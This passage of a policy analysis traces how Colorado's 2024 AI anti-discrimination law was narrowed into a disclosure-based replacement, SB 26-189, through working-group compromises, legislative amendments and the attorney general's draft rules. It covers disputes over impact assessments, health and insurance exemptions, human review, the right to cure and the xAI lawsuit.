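**Impact assessments.** These disappeared completely, a loss that became one of the main disputes over the draft's scope.

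The groups had also asked for a stronger law. They did not much like the duty of care, arguing that American law prohibits discrimination whether or not a company was careful, so the duty suggested a laxer standard for companies using software. They wanted a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems instead. The working group's draft removed the duty without adding a ban, but it preserved existing discrimination law and stated that developers could be liable under it. That met the groups' objection to a laxer standard but gave up a tool that might have prevented some discrimination before anyone had to sue.

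Their other requests mostly failed:

| What the groups wanted | March draft |
|---|---|
| Let consumers and local district attorneys enforce the law in court | Refused; only the attorney general could |
| Allow a cure only for inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 people and that reasonable diligence could not have found | Refused; 90 days for most violations |
| Test whether systems work, and whether they break labor, privacy or consumer protection law | Refused; no assessments of any kind |
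| Narrow the small-business exemption | Exemption removed, along with the tasks it covered |
| If legislators reopened the trade secret exemption, remove it | Exemption kept, but companies must say when they withhold something |

### Why advocates accepted less

The 2024 law was already a compromise for these groups. They told the task force that labor and consumer organizations had opposed the original bill, and that many provisions industry wanted to change were concessions "that labor/consumer groups aren't thrilled with either." They warned that if industry reopened those provisions, they would push for changes in the opposite direction.

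By August 2025, many of these groups had become willing to replace the law. Pluribus News' *Consumer, labor groups back plan to replace Colorado AI law* described a broad coalition backing Senator Rodriguez's shorter bill, which supporters called the AI Sunshine Act, even though it was "a significant retrenchment." Government Technology counted more than 50 supporting organizations, including CDT, the ACLU of Colorado and the Cross-Disability Coalition. The signers of the 2024 letter who joined them had therefore agreed to scale the law back substantially before the working group met.

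One reason was that they feared something worse. Colorado AFL-CIO's *AI Special Session 2025* (2025) accused Polis of wanting to severely weaken or repeal the existing protections. ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination* presented the bill partly as a way to stop a rival proposal that the bill's supporters called the "Big Tech Immunity Act". David Seligman, head of Towards Justice, said the Sunshine Act was "not the final word but it is an extremely important step".

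The August bill's main attraction for advocates was joint and several liability, and they had been prepared to give up the assessments and the duty of care to get it. In March they gave up all three in return for a ban on some indemnity clauses, a real standard for human review, and the support of business groups that had opposed the August deal. That support mattered because the 2024 law had still not taken effect.

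The fullest public defenses of the compromise came only in May, when the bill was before the legislature. Fox testified, "Tradeoffs and concessions were made on all sides," and warned that amendments could upset the balance. In a Denver Post story reprinted by the Miami Herald, Hall, who does not appear to have been on the working group, said the old law was like walking and the new bill was "going back a little bit to a crawl." He thought the bill put more of the burden on individuals but still gave them "some traction for accountability."

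Hall was comparing the bill with the 2024 law, which had become less likely to take effect because Attorney General Weiser had agreed in April, after xAI sued, to suspend its enforcement. The lawsuit cannot explain the advocates' votes, because the working group voted in March, when they could still hope that a deadlock would bring the 2024 law into force on 30 June. Fox described the negotiations, so his account is better evidence of why the advocates agreed, but he did not say which concessions they had received for giving up the assessments.

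## What objections were raised to the draft's scope?

Critics raised opposing objections to the scope of the March draft and the bill that followed it. Labor and research groups thought companies would have to do too little. Some employment lawyers thought the text covered ordinary software that is not AI, and a telemedicine group thought it covered too many clinics.

Lawyers and reporters pointed out problems soon after the draft's release, but the labor and research groups objected in May, to SB 26-189. That bill was nearly identical to the draft apart from the right to cure, so most of the May objections to scope also apply to the draft, but they are not evidence of what those groups thought in March.

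### No duty to look for discrimination

Nobody quoted in the March news reports objected to losing the duty of care, the impact assessments or the yearly reviews. Miller (2026), in *Colorado AI Act would be transformed by working group's proposed changes*, described a move from a broad anti-discrimination regime to a "narrower, disclosure-driven framework". In its analysis, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomed the same change as the removal of "vague standards".

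The objections came at a Senate committee hearing on 5 May, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). Robert Lindgren, communications director of the Colorado AFL-CIO, said workers would have fewer protections without the risk analyses, impact assessments and annual reports in the 2024 law. Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology, wanted developers and deployers to audit their systems and report the results every year.

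Oduro asked for more than the 2024 law required. Under that law, deployers could do their yearly assessments themselves and did not have to file the results. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the public could not obtain it through an open records request. Developers had to describe their testing to customers but did not have to conduct a yearly audit.

Still, the old assessments could have found differences between groups that the new notices could not. Suppose a lender's software approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants with similar finances. Under the draft, each rejected applicant would get a letter describing the software's role in the decision. The letters could all be accurate without revealing the difference in approval rates. The 2024 law required the lender to check each year that its software was not causing discrimination, and a competent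 check would have compared those rates.

Senator Rodriguez, who sponsored both the 2024 law and SB 26-189, partly agreed with the critics. Colorado Newsline reported that he told the committee the new bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". He also said it was less comprehensive than his old law and that he was "not happy with that". He had made the same comparison when the bill came out on 1 May, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The bill did not require testing, but "no requirements" was an exaggeration, since companies would still have had to send notices, keep records and consider requests for review.

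The best reply is that discrimination would remain illegal and that both software makers and their customers could be liable for it. Dennis Dougherty, head of the Colorado AFL-CIO, made a version of this argument on 1 May, four days before Lindgren's criticism. Speaking for the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, he said the compromise offered "a path to hold developers and businesses using AI accountable", The Gazette (2026) reported. His position is compatible with Lindgren's, because Lindgren asked for changes to the bill, not its rejection.

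Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to test their software, but people must suspect discrimination before they sue, and rejected loan applicants would have little evidence of it. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, doubted that notices would protect people much. He said in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (21 May 2026) that even the companies using these tools do not understand them well enough to know whether they discriminate. He did expect disclosures to build up until there was "a reckoning", but if he is right, they will do little for people the software rejects before then.

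Legislators could have encouraged testing without requiring it. The same article describes California civil rights rules that let an employer accused of AI discrimination cite its own audits in its defense, which some lawyers called a "backdoor mandate". A Connecticut bill took a similar approach. The March draft gave companies no such incentive to audit.

### The exemption for hospitals

The AI Policy Working Group wrote that the new rules "shall not apply to covered entities and their business associates" under HIPAA, except in decisions about employment and financial assistance. The enacted law kept both exceptions, according to a Colorado Hospital Association issue brief (2026).

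No patient or consumer group seems to have publicly attacked this exemption in March. Adam Fox came closest a week after the draft, when he complained that patients seldom know when these systems affect their care, but he did not mention the exemption.

The law firm Snell & Wilmer (2026) wrote that the 2024 law probably covered any AI tool in Colorado that influenced clinical decisions, insurance determinations, patient access or health care prices. This reading is somewhat too broad, because the law exempted systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, as well as systems that met federal standards at least as strict as Colorado's. Software with federal clearance to look for tumors in chest scans would have been exempt under the 2024 law too.

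The draft would have affected the software that hospitals use to ration services more. Suppose a hospital uses a program to choose which diabetic patients get a weekly call from a nurse. Under the 2024 law, the hospital would probably have had to assess the program for discrimination and give a patient the main reasons for leaving her out. Under the draft, she would have received a general notice that the hospital used "advanced technologies".

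Hospitals defended the exemption by arguing that health care was already heavily regulated. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, undercut that argument in a 4 May letter to the Senate committee, although it wanted an even wider exemption. It complained that SB 26-189 exempted clinics covered by HIPAA but not cash-only clinics that follow HIPAA voluntarily, and saw no reason for the distinction because HIPAA "does not have any specific provisions for the use of automated decision making". This is a good argument for treating the two kinds of clinic alike, but legislators could do that by exempting neither. And if HIPAA has no rules on automated decisions, it is a poor substitute for a law that has them.

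ATA Action also objected that the bill's exemption applied only to providers operating from a location in Colorado. A telehealth company could have had to follow two sets of rules for doctors who held the same Colorado license and treated the same patients. The March draft required only that the organization do business in the state. It also exempted providers subject to the Health Care Availability Act, Colorado's medical malpractice law, and those providers may have included some of the cash-only clinics. Telemedicine companies therefore probably had less to object to in March than in May.

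The group's third complaint applies to both texts. The draft excluded "routine scheduling", but the date of an appointment can determine whether a patient gets care in time. The working group had partly addressed this by limiting the exclusion to decisions that do not materially affect access. The exclusion clearly applies when a clinic's software moves a checkup from Tuesday to Wednesday, and almost certainly does not when the software makes a patient with chest pain wait four months. A clinic without the HIPAA exemption would have had to decide whether the exclusion covered a three-week delay.

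### The exemption for insurers

Insurers subject to the state's separate law on algorithms would have been "deemed compliant with this part 17 in the practice of insurance". Someone refused life insurance because of a computer's score would therefore have had to rely on the separate law and on any notices the insurance commissioner required.

This is a fairly weak criticism of the March draft, because the 2024 law treated the same insurers even better. Under the law as the Colorado General Assembly passed it, such an insurer was "in full compliance" with every provision, including when hiring, and so was a developer whose system the insurer used. The working group limited the exemption to insurance business and did not extend it to developers.

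Legislators were also addressing one of the most worrying uses, decisions about health coverage, in a separate bill. Legilist's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) summarizes House Bill 26-1139, which the House passed on 16 March, the day before the draft's release. The bill set rules for AI systems that health insurers and others use to decide whether to cover treatment, including a rule that a system could not base its decision solely on data about groups. An insurer could not, for example, refuse to pay for a patient's third week of rehabilitation only because most patients leave after two. The Sum & Substance reported that the bill would also make coverage decisions subject to human review, and that it passed its Senate committee 5–0 on 5 May. The bill would not have helped people refused car, home or life insurance.

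### Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable"

Government Technology noted in March that the draft's wording might leave some people without a review. The counterargument, which The Sum & Substance reported the same month, was that companies and schools had feared spending most of their staff time on appeals.

Argento, Gordon and Wang (2026), lawyers at Littler, a firm that represents employers, analyzed the enacted law in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*. The law kept the draft's phrase "commercially reasonable". They pointed out that an automated tool may not be worth buying if the employer must also set up a parallel process for human review. In that case, they thought, the employer may have a reasonable argument that the review is not commercially reasonable.

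If courts accepted this argument in general, the right to a review would be weakest where employers relied most on software to save labor. But the argument would often be weak, because reviews would take less time than the software saved. The Denver trucking company's ranking tool, for example, spared its recruiter 70 hours of reading 280 applications. If one in ten of those applicants asked for a review, the reviews would take seven hours and the company would still save 63. The argument would be stronger for a shop that hires one person a year and would have to train a reviewer specially.

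It might also be stronger for a very large employer. Cody Barela, a technology lawyer in Denver, told Bloomberg Government that businesses with thousands of applicants might not be able to review every rejection. But they would only have to review those of people who asked. The words "to the extent" also suggest that a company with 5,000 requests should review as many as it reasonably can instead of refusing them all, though the working group did not explain how the company should choose among them.

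In May, privacy lawyer David Stauss summed up the remaining protections as "limited rights in narrow circumstances", IAPP reported. That is a fair description of the right to review.

### Software that is not AI

Argento and Gordon, two of the Littler lawyers, had also analyzed the March draft before legislators introduced a bill. They thought it would greatly reduce employers' work overall. But they warned that its definition of ADMT would "substantially expand" the technology the law covered, because it included "any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to generate output" for decisions about people, whether or not the technology makes inferences.

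Other analysts described the draft as narrower. Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote that it would cover only more significant uses of AI, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for businesses, pointed to broader exemptions for routine business software. The draft did narrow the uses covered, since a program's output had to affect the result of an important decision, but it also widened the technology covered to include some programs that are not AI.

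Suppose a warehouse gives job applicants two points for each year of experience, subtracts one for each year out of work, and automatically rejects anyone with fewer than six points. Its competitor across the road rejects applicants with a machine-learning tool. Their main duties would have been:

| Employer's tool | Under the 2024 law | Under the March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Probably none, because the formula infers nothing | Notice, letter after a rejection, correction of data, review if commercially reasonable, records |
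| Machine-learning tool | Reasonable care, risk program, yearly assessment and review, public statement, notice, reasons for a rejection, correction of data, appeal | The same as for the fixed formula |

The first warehouse is worse off under the draft and the second is much better off. Argento and Gordon were right that some employers who had never needed to think about the AI law would have to comply with its replacement, though they would have far fewer tasks to complete.

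The working group does not seem to have answered them publicly, though its exclusion for basic software, such as simple spreadsheets, partly addresses them. That exclusion could produce odd results. The first warehouse might have had no duties if it kept its points in a spreadsheet and a clerk studied the totals before deciding, but it would have had all of them if it built the same formula into its hiring website.

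There is also a good reason not to limit the law to AI. The warehouse's formula penalizes time out of work, so it could disadvantage women who left jobs to raise children just as much as a machine-learning tool could. A rejected applicant has the same interest in knowing about either. A law limited to AI would also invite companies to argue about whether their software infers anything.

### Data about workers and job applicants

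Argento and Gordon also objected that the draft left unclear whether the Colorado Privacy Act's duties would now extend to data about employees and applicants. The draft let people correct personal data "consistent with section 6-1-1306", which is part of that act.

The draft's definition of "consumer" left employers' duties to workers unclear. The AI Policy Working Group gave the word the same meaning as in the privacy act, then added employees and job applicants "for purposes of this part 17". An employer could read this in three ways. It might owe workers nothing new, because the privacy act did not cover them. It might owe them only the rights the draft mentioned, such as correcting an attendance record that had cost someone a promotion. Or it might also owe them the privacy act's other rights, such as asking a company to delete personal data.

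The second reading seems best, since the group is unlikely to have added workers to the definition just to give them nothing. The phrase "for purposes of this part 17" also suggests that the group did not mean to rewrite the privacy act. But Argento and Gordon seem to have leaned toward the first reading on corrections, because they listed "complying with correction requests" among the duties that the draft would remove. In their May analysis with Wang, they left that item off and told employers that the enacted law gave workers a right to correct inaccurate data.

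### A tool that only summarizes résumés

Suppose a hotel in Pueblo receives 120 applications for maintenance supervisor. A program condenses each résumé into five lines, and the manager reads only the summaries. One applicant led a repair crew of eight in the Army, but his summary mentions only "military service". The manager rejects him for lack of leadership experience.

Under the 2024 law, the hotel would probably have had duties toward him, because the law covered AI-generated "content" about a person that a company used as a basis for an important decision. The hotel's best defense would have been that the program performed only a "narrow procedural task".

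The AI Policy Working Group's draft excluded such programs in two places. ADMT did not include a tool "used solely to summarize" or otherwise prepare information "for human review of administrative processing". That last phrase is puzzling, because a manager choosing a supervisor is not reviewing administrative processing, and "of" may be a mistake for "or". A second, clearer exclusion applied when a system summarized information for a person to review and did not produce a score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference that materially affects the outcome".

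The hotel would probably have owed the applicant nothing, even though he lost the job because of the summary. He could argue that leaving out his crew was an inference about what mattered. But every summary leaves something out, so the draft's exclusion would be almost meaningless if that argument succeeded.

The hotel would lose the exclusion if the program also labeled applicants "strong match" or "weak match", because that is a classification. Barela predicted in May that some makers of hiring software would try to avoid their obligations by saying their product was "just to organize". This could free the maker from its duty to provide documentation, which depended mainly on how it had marketed, configured or sold the product. The hotel would still have its duties, because they depended on how it used the labels. It could then have to explain the program's role to rejected applicants without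 the information it needed from the maker.

Legislators later changed the first exclusion slightly. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), it applies to a tool "used by an individual solely to summarize". The exclusion may therefore not cover programs that process résumés without anyone operating them, but the wording leaves this unclear.

### A tool that scores résumés for a manager who reads them all

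Now suppose the program gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the manager reads all 120 applications in full with the score printed at the top. He rejects a woman who scored 58. The exclusions for summaries do not apply, so the draft's coverage of the program depends on whether the score "materially influences" his decision.

The test had two parts: the score had to be more than a trivial factor, and it had to affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision was made. Law firms summarized the same test in SB 26-189 differently. Reed Smith (2026) treated scoring as one way to be more than a trivial factor, which would make it fairly easy to show that the law applied. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Bias Audit Law With New Transparency Framework* summarized the test as requiring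 a factor that "actually affects the outcome".

Fisher Phillips's reading is closer to the March text, which joined the two parts with "and". But the working group listed scoring among the ways of affecting an outcome, so the applicant could argue that a score the manager took seriously was enough.

If a hiring manager used AI scores to choose between two equally good candidates, the draft applied to the one he rejected, but it did not apply if he ignored the scores. In the harder case, which is probably also the most common, he sees a candidate's score of 58, reads her application a little more skeptically because of it, and rejects her for reasons he sincerely believes are his own. Neither of them can find out what he would have decided without the score. They would not have needed to under the 2024 law, which applied if the score could have changed the decision.

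The hotel would also have had to post its notice before it knew whether any score would matter. A cautious employer would notify everyone, since adding a link to the application page takes almost no effort.

The draft's wording on what follows a rejection is more awkward. It required a letter when a company had "used" covered ADMT in a decision that went against someone, but let the person request human review only when the technology "materially influences" that decision. If the scores swayed the manager in some cases, the hotel might have had to send a letter to every applicant he rejected, while only those whose own score had affected the decision could ask for a review. The hotel would have made the first judgment about which applicants qualified.

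## Did these positions hold when the draft became law?

Most of the March positions held. All seven publicly known members of the working group spoke well of SB 26-189, the bill that legislators based on the March draft. No witness opposed it at its first hearing, and only seven legislators voted against it on final reading. But several disputes that the group had settled in private soon resurfaced, first in requests for amendments and then in comments on Attorney General Phil Weiser's rules for applying the law. As of early December 2026, less than a month before companies' duties were to begin, Weiser did not appear to have adopted final rules.

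### What legislators changed

Senator Rodriguez introduced the bill on 1 May with Senate President James Coleman, another Denver Democrat. The Gazette reported that Rodriguez called it "98%" the working group's proposal and said the only change he had requested was an expiry date for the right to cure. The bill also shortened the cure period from 90 days to 60.

From 1 January 2030 the attorney general could sue a company without warning it first. Rodriguez compared the March version to a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Colorado Newsline, and thought companies should know by 2030 whether they were giving people the required disclosures.

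Legislators also fixed a timing problem in the March draft, which set the attorney general's rulemaking deadline before the act took effect. The Colorado General Assembly lists the enacted law as effective from 14 May 2026, with companies' duties starting the following January. This let Attorney General Weiser begin work on the rules at once.

### Rodriguez's regrets

Rodriguez sponsored a bill, as he had offered to do in March. In a Colorado Chamber of Commerce podcast, covered in The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026), he acknowledged its limits, describing it as "more just like a notice bill". He had wanted developers to test their systems for discrimination, and he thought the risk of liability would still give them a reason to.

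He sounded less content at the hearing on 5 May, where he regretted that the bill was less comprehensive than his 2024 law. He blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending to influence AI policy, which he said could probably have built a wing at the Capitol.

Newsline's report gives no figure for the spending. Heavy spending is plausible, since roughly 150 lobbyists worked on his bill in August 2025, but its effect is harder to determine. Consumer and civil rights groups had also voted for the March draft, in a working group with no lobbyists as members.

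Rodriguez's second reason was that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". Yet on the podcast he had said he did not structure the bill to meet federal concerns. Perhaps he meant that he had written no clause to satisfy the federal government, but that its hostility to the old law had weakened his bargaining position.

He was more positive again when the Senate passed the bill. He said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' press release *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people refused a home or a job "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The bill did not quite give them that because, like the March draft, it did not require companies to state their principal reasons.

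### The hearing on 5 May

The Colorado General Assembly's official summary lists 23 witnesses before the Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee. Twelve supported the bill and ten asked for amendments. Berrick Abramson, who had facilitated the working group, was neutral.

| Position | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Support | ACLU of Colorado; Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition (two witnesses); Community Economic Defense Project; Colorado Technology Association (two witnesses); Colorado Education Association; Colorado Association of School Executives; Colorado Hospital Association; Colorado Consumer Health Initiative; American College of Emergency Physicians, Colorado chapter; Dr. Michelle Dally, for herself |
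| Amend | Colorado Chamber of Commerce; Communications Workers Local 7799; Boulder Area Labor Council; Data & Society Research Institute; Consumer Data Industry Association; American Innovators Network; Consumer Reports; Towards Justice; Women's Foundation of Colorado; Jed Brown, for himself |
| Neutral | Berrick Abramson, facilitator |

The Sum & Substance also reported that Andrew Wood of TechNet and Robert Lindgren of the Colorado AFL-CIO asked for changes. Lindgren objected to losing the 2024 law's assessments. Neither man is on the official list, but they may have sent written testimony, which the committee filed separately.

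Both industry groups and advocates split over the bill. The Colorado Technology Association, whose president had sat on the working group, supported it, while two other technology groups, TechNet and the American Innovators Network, wanted changes. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition launched a week after the March draft, had said it was "cautiously optimistic" about the bill. At the hearing, five of its 16 member organizations supported the bill and three asked for amendments. At least three of the five supporters had people in the working group, while none of the three that wanted amendments is known to have had any.

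That pattern makes sense because people who had spent months trading concessions knew what they had given up for each clause, and an amendment in their favor could have led to one against them. Groups outside the talks had nothing similar to lose. However, the pattern may be less clear than it looks, because unnamed unions had also approved the draft in March. A union could have voted yes then and asked for amendments in May without contradicting itself, since nearly every member had asked for revisions.

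Hospitals, which seem to have said nothing publicly in March, now supported the bill. The Colorado Hospital Association told The Gazette that it also favored extra safeguards for patients when no Colorado-based provider oversees an AI tool. This conflicted with the telemedicine lobby's complaint, made the day before the hearing, that the health care exemption covered only providers operating from Colorado.

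Business support was sometimes lukewarm. Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president who had been closely involved in the negotiations, said more businesses could now say, "This is slightly better than 205." Adam Burrows, the investor who had voted for the March draft without changes, called the bill "a massive improvement" on the 2024 law and objected only to the new expiry date.

### Did the Colorado Chamber support the bill?

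The official summary records that Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, "testified to amend the bill". Axios reported that the Chamber had expressed support, and The Sum & Substance described Furman in a photo caption as testifying for the bill.

Before the hearing, Furman told The Gazette that the Chamber was taking an "amend" position, a formal label for groups that want changes. But she also thought the bill struck a reasonable balance and was probably as strong as it could be, and that lawmakers had largely respected the working group's consensus. At the hearing, she told senators, "We found the balance that addresses the interests of businesses and consumers".

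The reports do not say which amendment the Chamber wanted. The expiry date is an obvious candidate, because it was the main departure from the text Furman had helped negotiate. In March she hoped the draft would stay "as intact as it can be", and her position in May was much the same.

### The right to cure

Unions wanted to abolish the right to cure. Jade Kelly, president of Communications Workers Local 7799, argued that it took away one of the main protections workers and consumers had against discrimination.

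She overstated this somewhat. The right to cure applies to breaches of the new law, such as a missing letter. A worker who suffers discrimination can still sue under older laws, and the employer cannot escape that claim by sending the letter late. But a worker who never gets a letter may never learn that software was involved, and an employer that expects a warning before any penalty has less reason to send letters on time.

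Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network asked Rodriguez to drop the expiry date instead. He called the notice a "critical Band-Aid" for an industry adjusting to new rules, especially for small developers whose products much larger companies use. Burrows thought a company founded a few years from now should have the same chance to correct a mistake as one operating today, because it may be just as unsure about the disclosures.

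Legislators kept Rodriguez's compromise, so neither side got what it wanted. Burrows is right that new companies will keep making beginners' mistakes, but a company founded in 2031 should have several years of rules, guidance and other firms' letters to work from. No company will have those in January 2027. The attorney general could also still choose to send a warning.

### Private lawsuits

Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked legislators to let people sue companies that broke the new law. He cited studies that had found widespread algorithmic discrimination, and he expected a very large number of complaints. He said the attorney general's office "is not resourced for the massive scale of violations needing remedies."

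Business leaders had fought hard to keep private lawsuits out of the bill, and in March Furman had praised their absence. Such lawsuits could make employers liable for large sums over procedural failures. If an employer's email system failed, 2,000 rejected applicants did not receive their letters, and each could claim $500, the employer would owe $1 million, even if the software had treated every applicant fairly.

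Brown's argument is strongest for small cases. If one landlord refuses to correct one tenant's record, the attorney general is unlikely to spend months on it, and the tenant has no way to enforce her right. The argument is weaker for discrimination, because people can already sue over that. Legislators left enforcement entirely to the attorney general, though they could have met both concerns by letting people ask a court to order the letter or the correction, without damages.

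### Proprietary information

The bill let people who received an adverse outcome find out the types and sources of personal data behind the decision. Wood, of TechNet, warned that this could force companies to reveal proprietary information. He wanted them to disclose only the categories of data.

Lenders compete partly on their choice of data, so a lender might reasonably want to hide which data companies it buys from. But suppose a tenant-screening company has confused a rental applicant with someone of the same name who was evicted. If the landlord tells her only that it used "rental history", she can do little with that information. If it also names the screening company, she can get the record corrected there before the next landlord buys it.

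Legislators kept the reference to sources but did not define how precisely a company had to identify them, so the argument moved to the attorney general's rules.

### The votes and the signature

The committee adopted two small amendments from Rodriguez and approved the bill 5–0. The Senate passed it 34–1 on 7 May, and the House passed an amended version 57–6 on 9 May. The Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, again by 34–1, one day before the session had to end. The 2024 law had drawn far more opposition in both chambers.

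Some legislators voted yes reluctantly. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, said during the final House debate that politicians across the country avoided the subject for fear of big technology donors. "I am a yes for today – because some regulation is better than none," he said, according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026).

Representative Titone appears to have made no public statement about the final bill. In March she doubted that the draft could pass without significant changes, but it passed largely without them, apart from the right to cure.

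In his letter convening the working group, Polis had written that Colorado should not act alone. When he signed the bill on 14 May, he called it "a model for the rest of the country", so he had become more comfortable with Colorado leading, at least with a lighter law. The Colorado Chamber was pleased that this bill and another business-backed one were the first he signed after the session.

### The "materially influence" test returns

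SB 26-189 kept the draft's "materially influence" test, which left companies to judge for themselves whether a score had mattered.

Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the rules would set standards for this test, for the letters people receive after an adverse outcome, and for human review. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October, and the department released a revised draft on 6 October.

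The fullest business response to the revised draft is from Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a national federation separate from Furman's group. According to his letter, the office would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if three things were true:

- the output concerned the person
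- the decision-maker had reviewed it
- it was "consistent with the outcome"

A company could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, for example that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information.

If the Pueblo hotel manager read 120 scored applications and rejected a woman with a low score, the hotel would have to presume that the score influenced him unless it could show that he had judged her application for himself. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove that the score had influenced the manager's thinking.

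Crenshaw has a point in objecting that the rule "conflates correlation with causation". Suppose the software gives low scores to 90 of the 120 applicants, and the manager would have rejected 100 of the 120 without seeing any scores. Even if the scores had nothing to do with his judgment, about 75 of his rejections would match a low score by chance, and the presumption would cover all 75.

But only the hotel has evidence of how the manager worked, so it makes sense for the hotel to produce it. The consequences of failing are also modest, because the hotel would mainly owe those 75 people a letter and a chance to ask for corrections and a review. Crenshaw also claims that the rule seems to erase the incentive for human review, but this is hard to reconcile with his own account of the rule, since independent review is one way to rebut the presumption.

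He wanted the office to replace the "consistent with the outcome" trigger with a test of whether the decision-maker had authority, understood the subject, looked at the relevant information independently and could reject the result. That would move Colorado closer to California, whose rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a California business can stay outside the rules if a person who understands the output analyzes it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. In 2024, consumer groups had warned Colorado's task force against that kind of test.

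Crenshaw also asked the office to confirm that fixed "if-then" rules do not count as covered technology, because they exercise no discretion. His change would benefit employers that screen applicants with a fixed points formula, which the March draft had also covered, and the people those employers reject would no longer get letters.

### The timetable

The revised rules kept the start date of 1 January 2027. The US Chamber wanted at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the tight schedule at the October hearing.

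The schedule is short, but it came from the March draft, which the working group's business members had voted for. Companies have also known the outline of their duties since May, although they could not know exactly what to put in the letters.

In a cover letter, the department said Weiser would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind future decisions. This objection is stronger than usual here because Weiser leaves office in January and his successor could take a different view.

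Companies also have the 60-day right to cure, at least for now. Crenshaw asked for clearer limits on its exceptions for "knowing" and "repeated" violations, which he thought should not cover isolated errors. If a lender sends the same defective letter to 400 people in one week, that might count as one error or as repeated violations. A rule on that point would help most companies more than a general promise of leniency.

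The promise of leniency also partly supports Brown's argument for private lawsuits. If the attorney general concentrates on the worst cases, people with ordinary complaints will have nobody to enforce the law for them.

### How much companies must disclose

Contrary to TechNet's position, the revised draft would require companies to identify data sources "by name", including data brokers, courts, schools and former employers. The office would also presume that a company knew where its vendors had obtained their information.

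Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with many vendors and said it could expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. He wanted companies to name categories of sources instead, such as "consumer reporting agencies". As a fallback, he suggested that a company name only its direct source. This fallback seems a reasonable compromise for the rental applicant. She would know which screening company to contact, though she might have to trace the error further back herself.

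The office also proposed treating a person's final score or rank as personal data that a company must hand over on request. A rejected job applicant could ask for her rank, which she might never have learned under the March draft. Crenshaw wanted to withhold the scores, arguing that people could use them to work out how a proprietary model operates. One applicant's rank reveals very little about a model, but a competitor or fraud ring that collected thousands of scores might learn much more.

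EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay wanted fuller disclosure. In July, before the first draft, their *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) urged the office to be as prescriptive as possible about what people learn after an adverse decision. They argued that people cannot correct an error without seeing the specific data a company used. They added that legislators had already eased the burden on businesses, so the office should read the remaining consumer rights broadly.

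Their proposals for the advance notice went well beyond the March draft, which required little more than a link. They wanted companies to explain:

- which personal information the system assessed, and how
- how much weight each characteristic had
- what data the developer had trained the system on
- how the company tested it
- whether it had undergone an impact assessment under the Colorado Privacy Act

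SB 26-189 removed the AI law's impact assessments, but it did not necessarily end all such assessments in Colorado, because the state's privacy act separately requires them for some automated profiling.

The three groups also asked the office to define an adverse outcome by what the affected person considers adverse. That would be difficult to apply. For example, a lender cannot know whether a borrower offered a loan at 7 percent had hoped for 6. The law also already defined the term, and the attorney general cannot replace that definition by rule.

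Their concern about chatbots was better founded. The March draft had left room for a company that used ChatGPT to produce a score for a decision to argue that the law did not apply, because the program does not usually generate scores. They asked the office to clarify that this would not exempt the company. They also endorsed further examples of covered decisions from the ACLU, whose Colorado affiliate had helped negotiate the draft and supported the bill.

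After the October hearing, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but said companies could use some of them to evade responsibility. Crenshaw had also welcomed parts of the revision, including some of the ways to rebut the presumption. Both sides thought the office had improved its text, but they still wanted opposite changes on disclosure.

### The xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block the 2024 law, arguing that it violated developers' right to free speech. The Justice Department joined the suit in the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

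The two sides agreed to pause the case. In an order of 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) allowed xAI to seek a preliminary injunction until 28 days after final adoption of rules for either the 2024 law or its replacement. The pause protected companies from penalties for violations until 14 days after the court ruled on the injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explained. The Gazette mistakenly described a 14-day stay.

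The court did not decide whether the 2024 law was constitutional. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the court granted the stay because a new bill would probably supersede the law. If xAI continues its challenge, it will have to rewrite much of its argument, because legislators have removed the duty of care. It could still object to having to supply documentation or to being liable for its customers' discrimination.

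### The Federal Trade Commission

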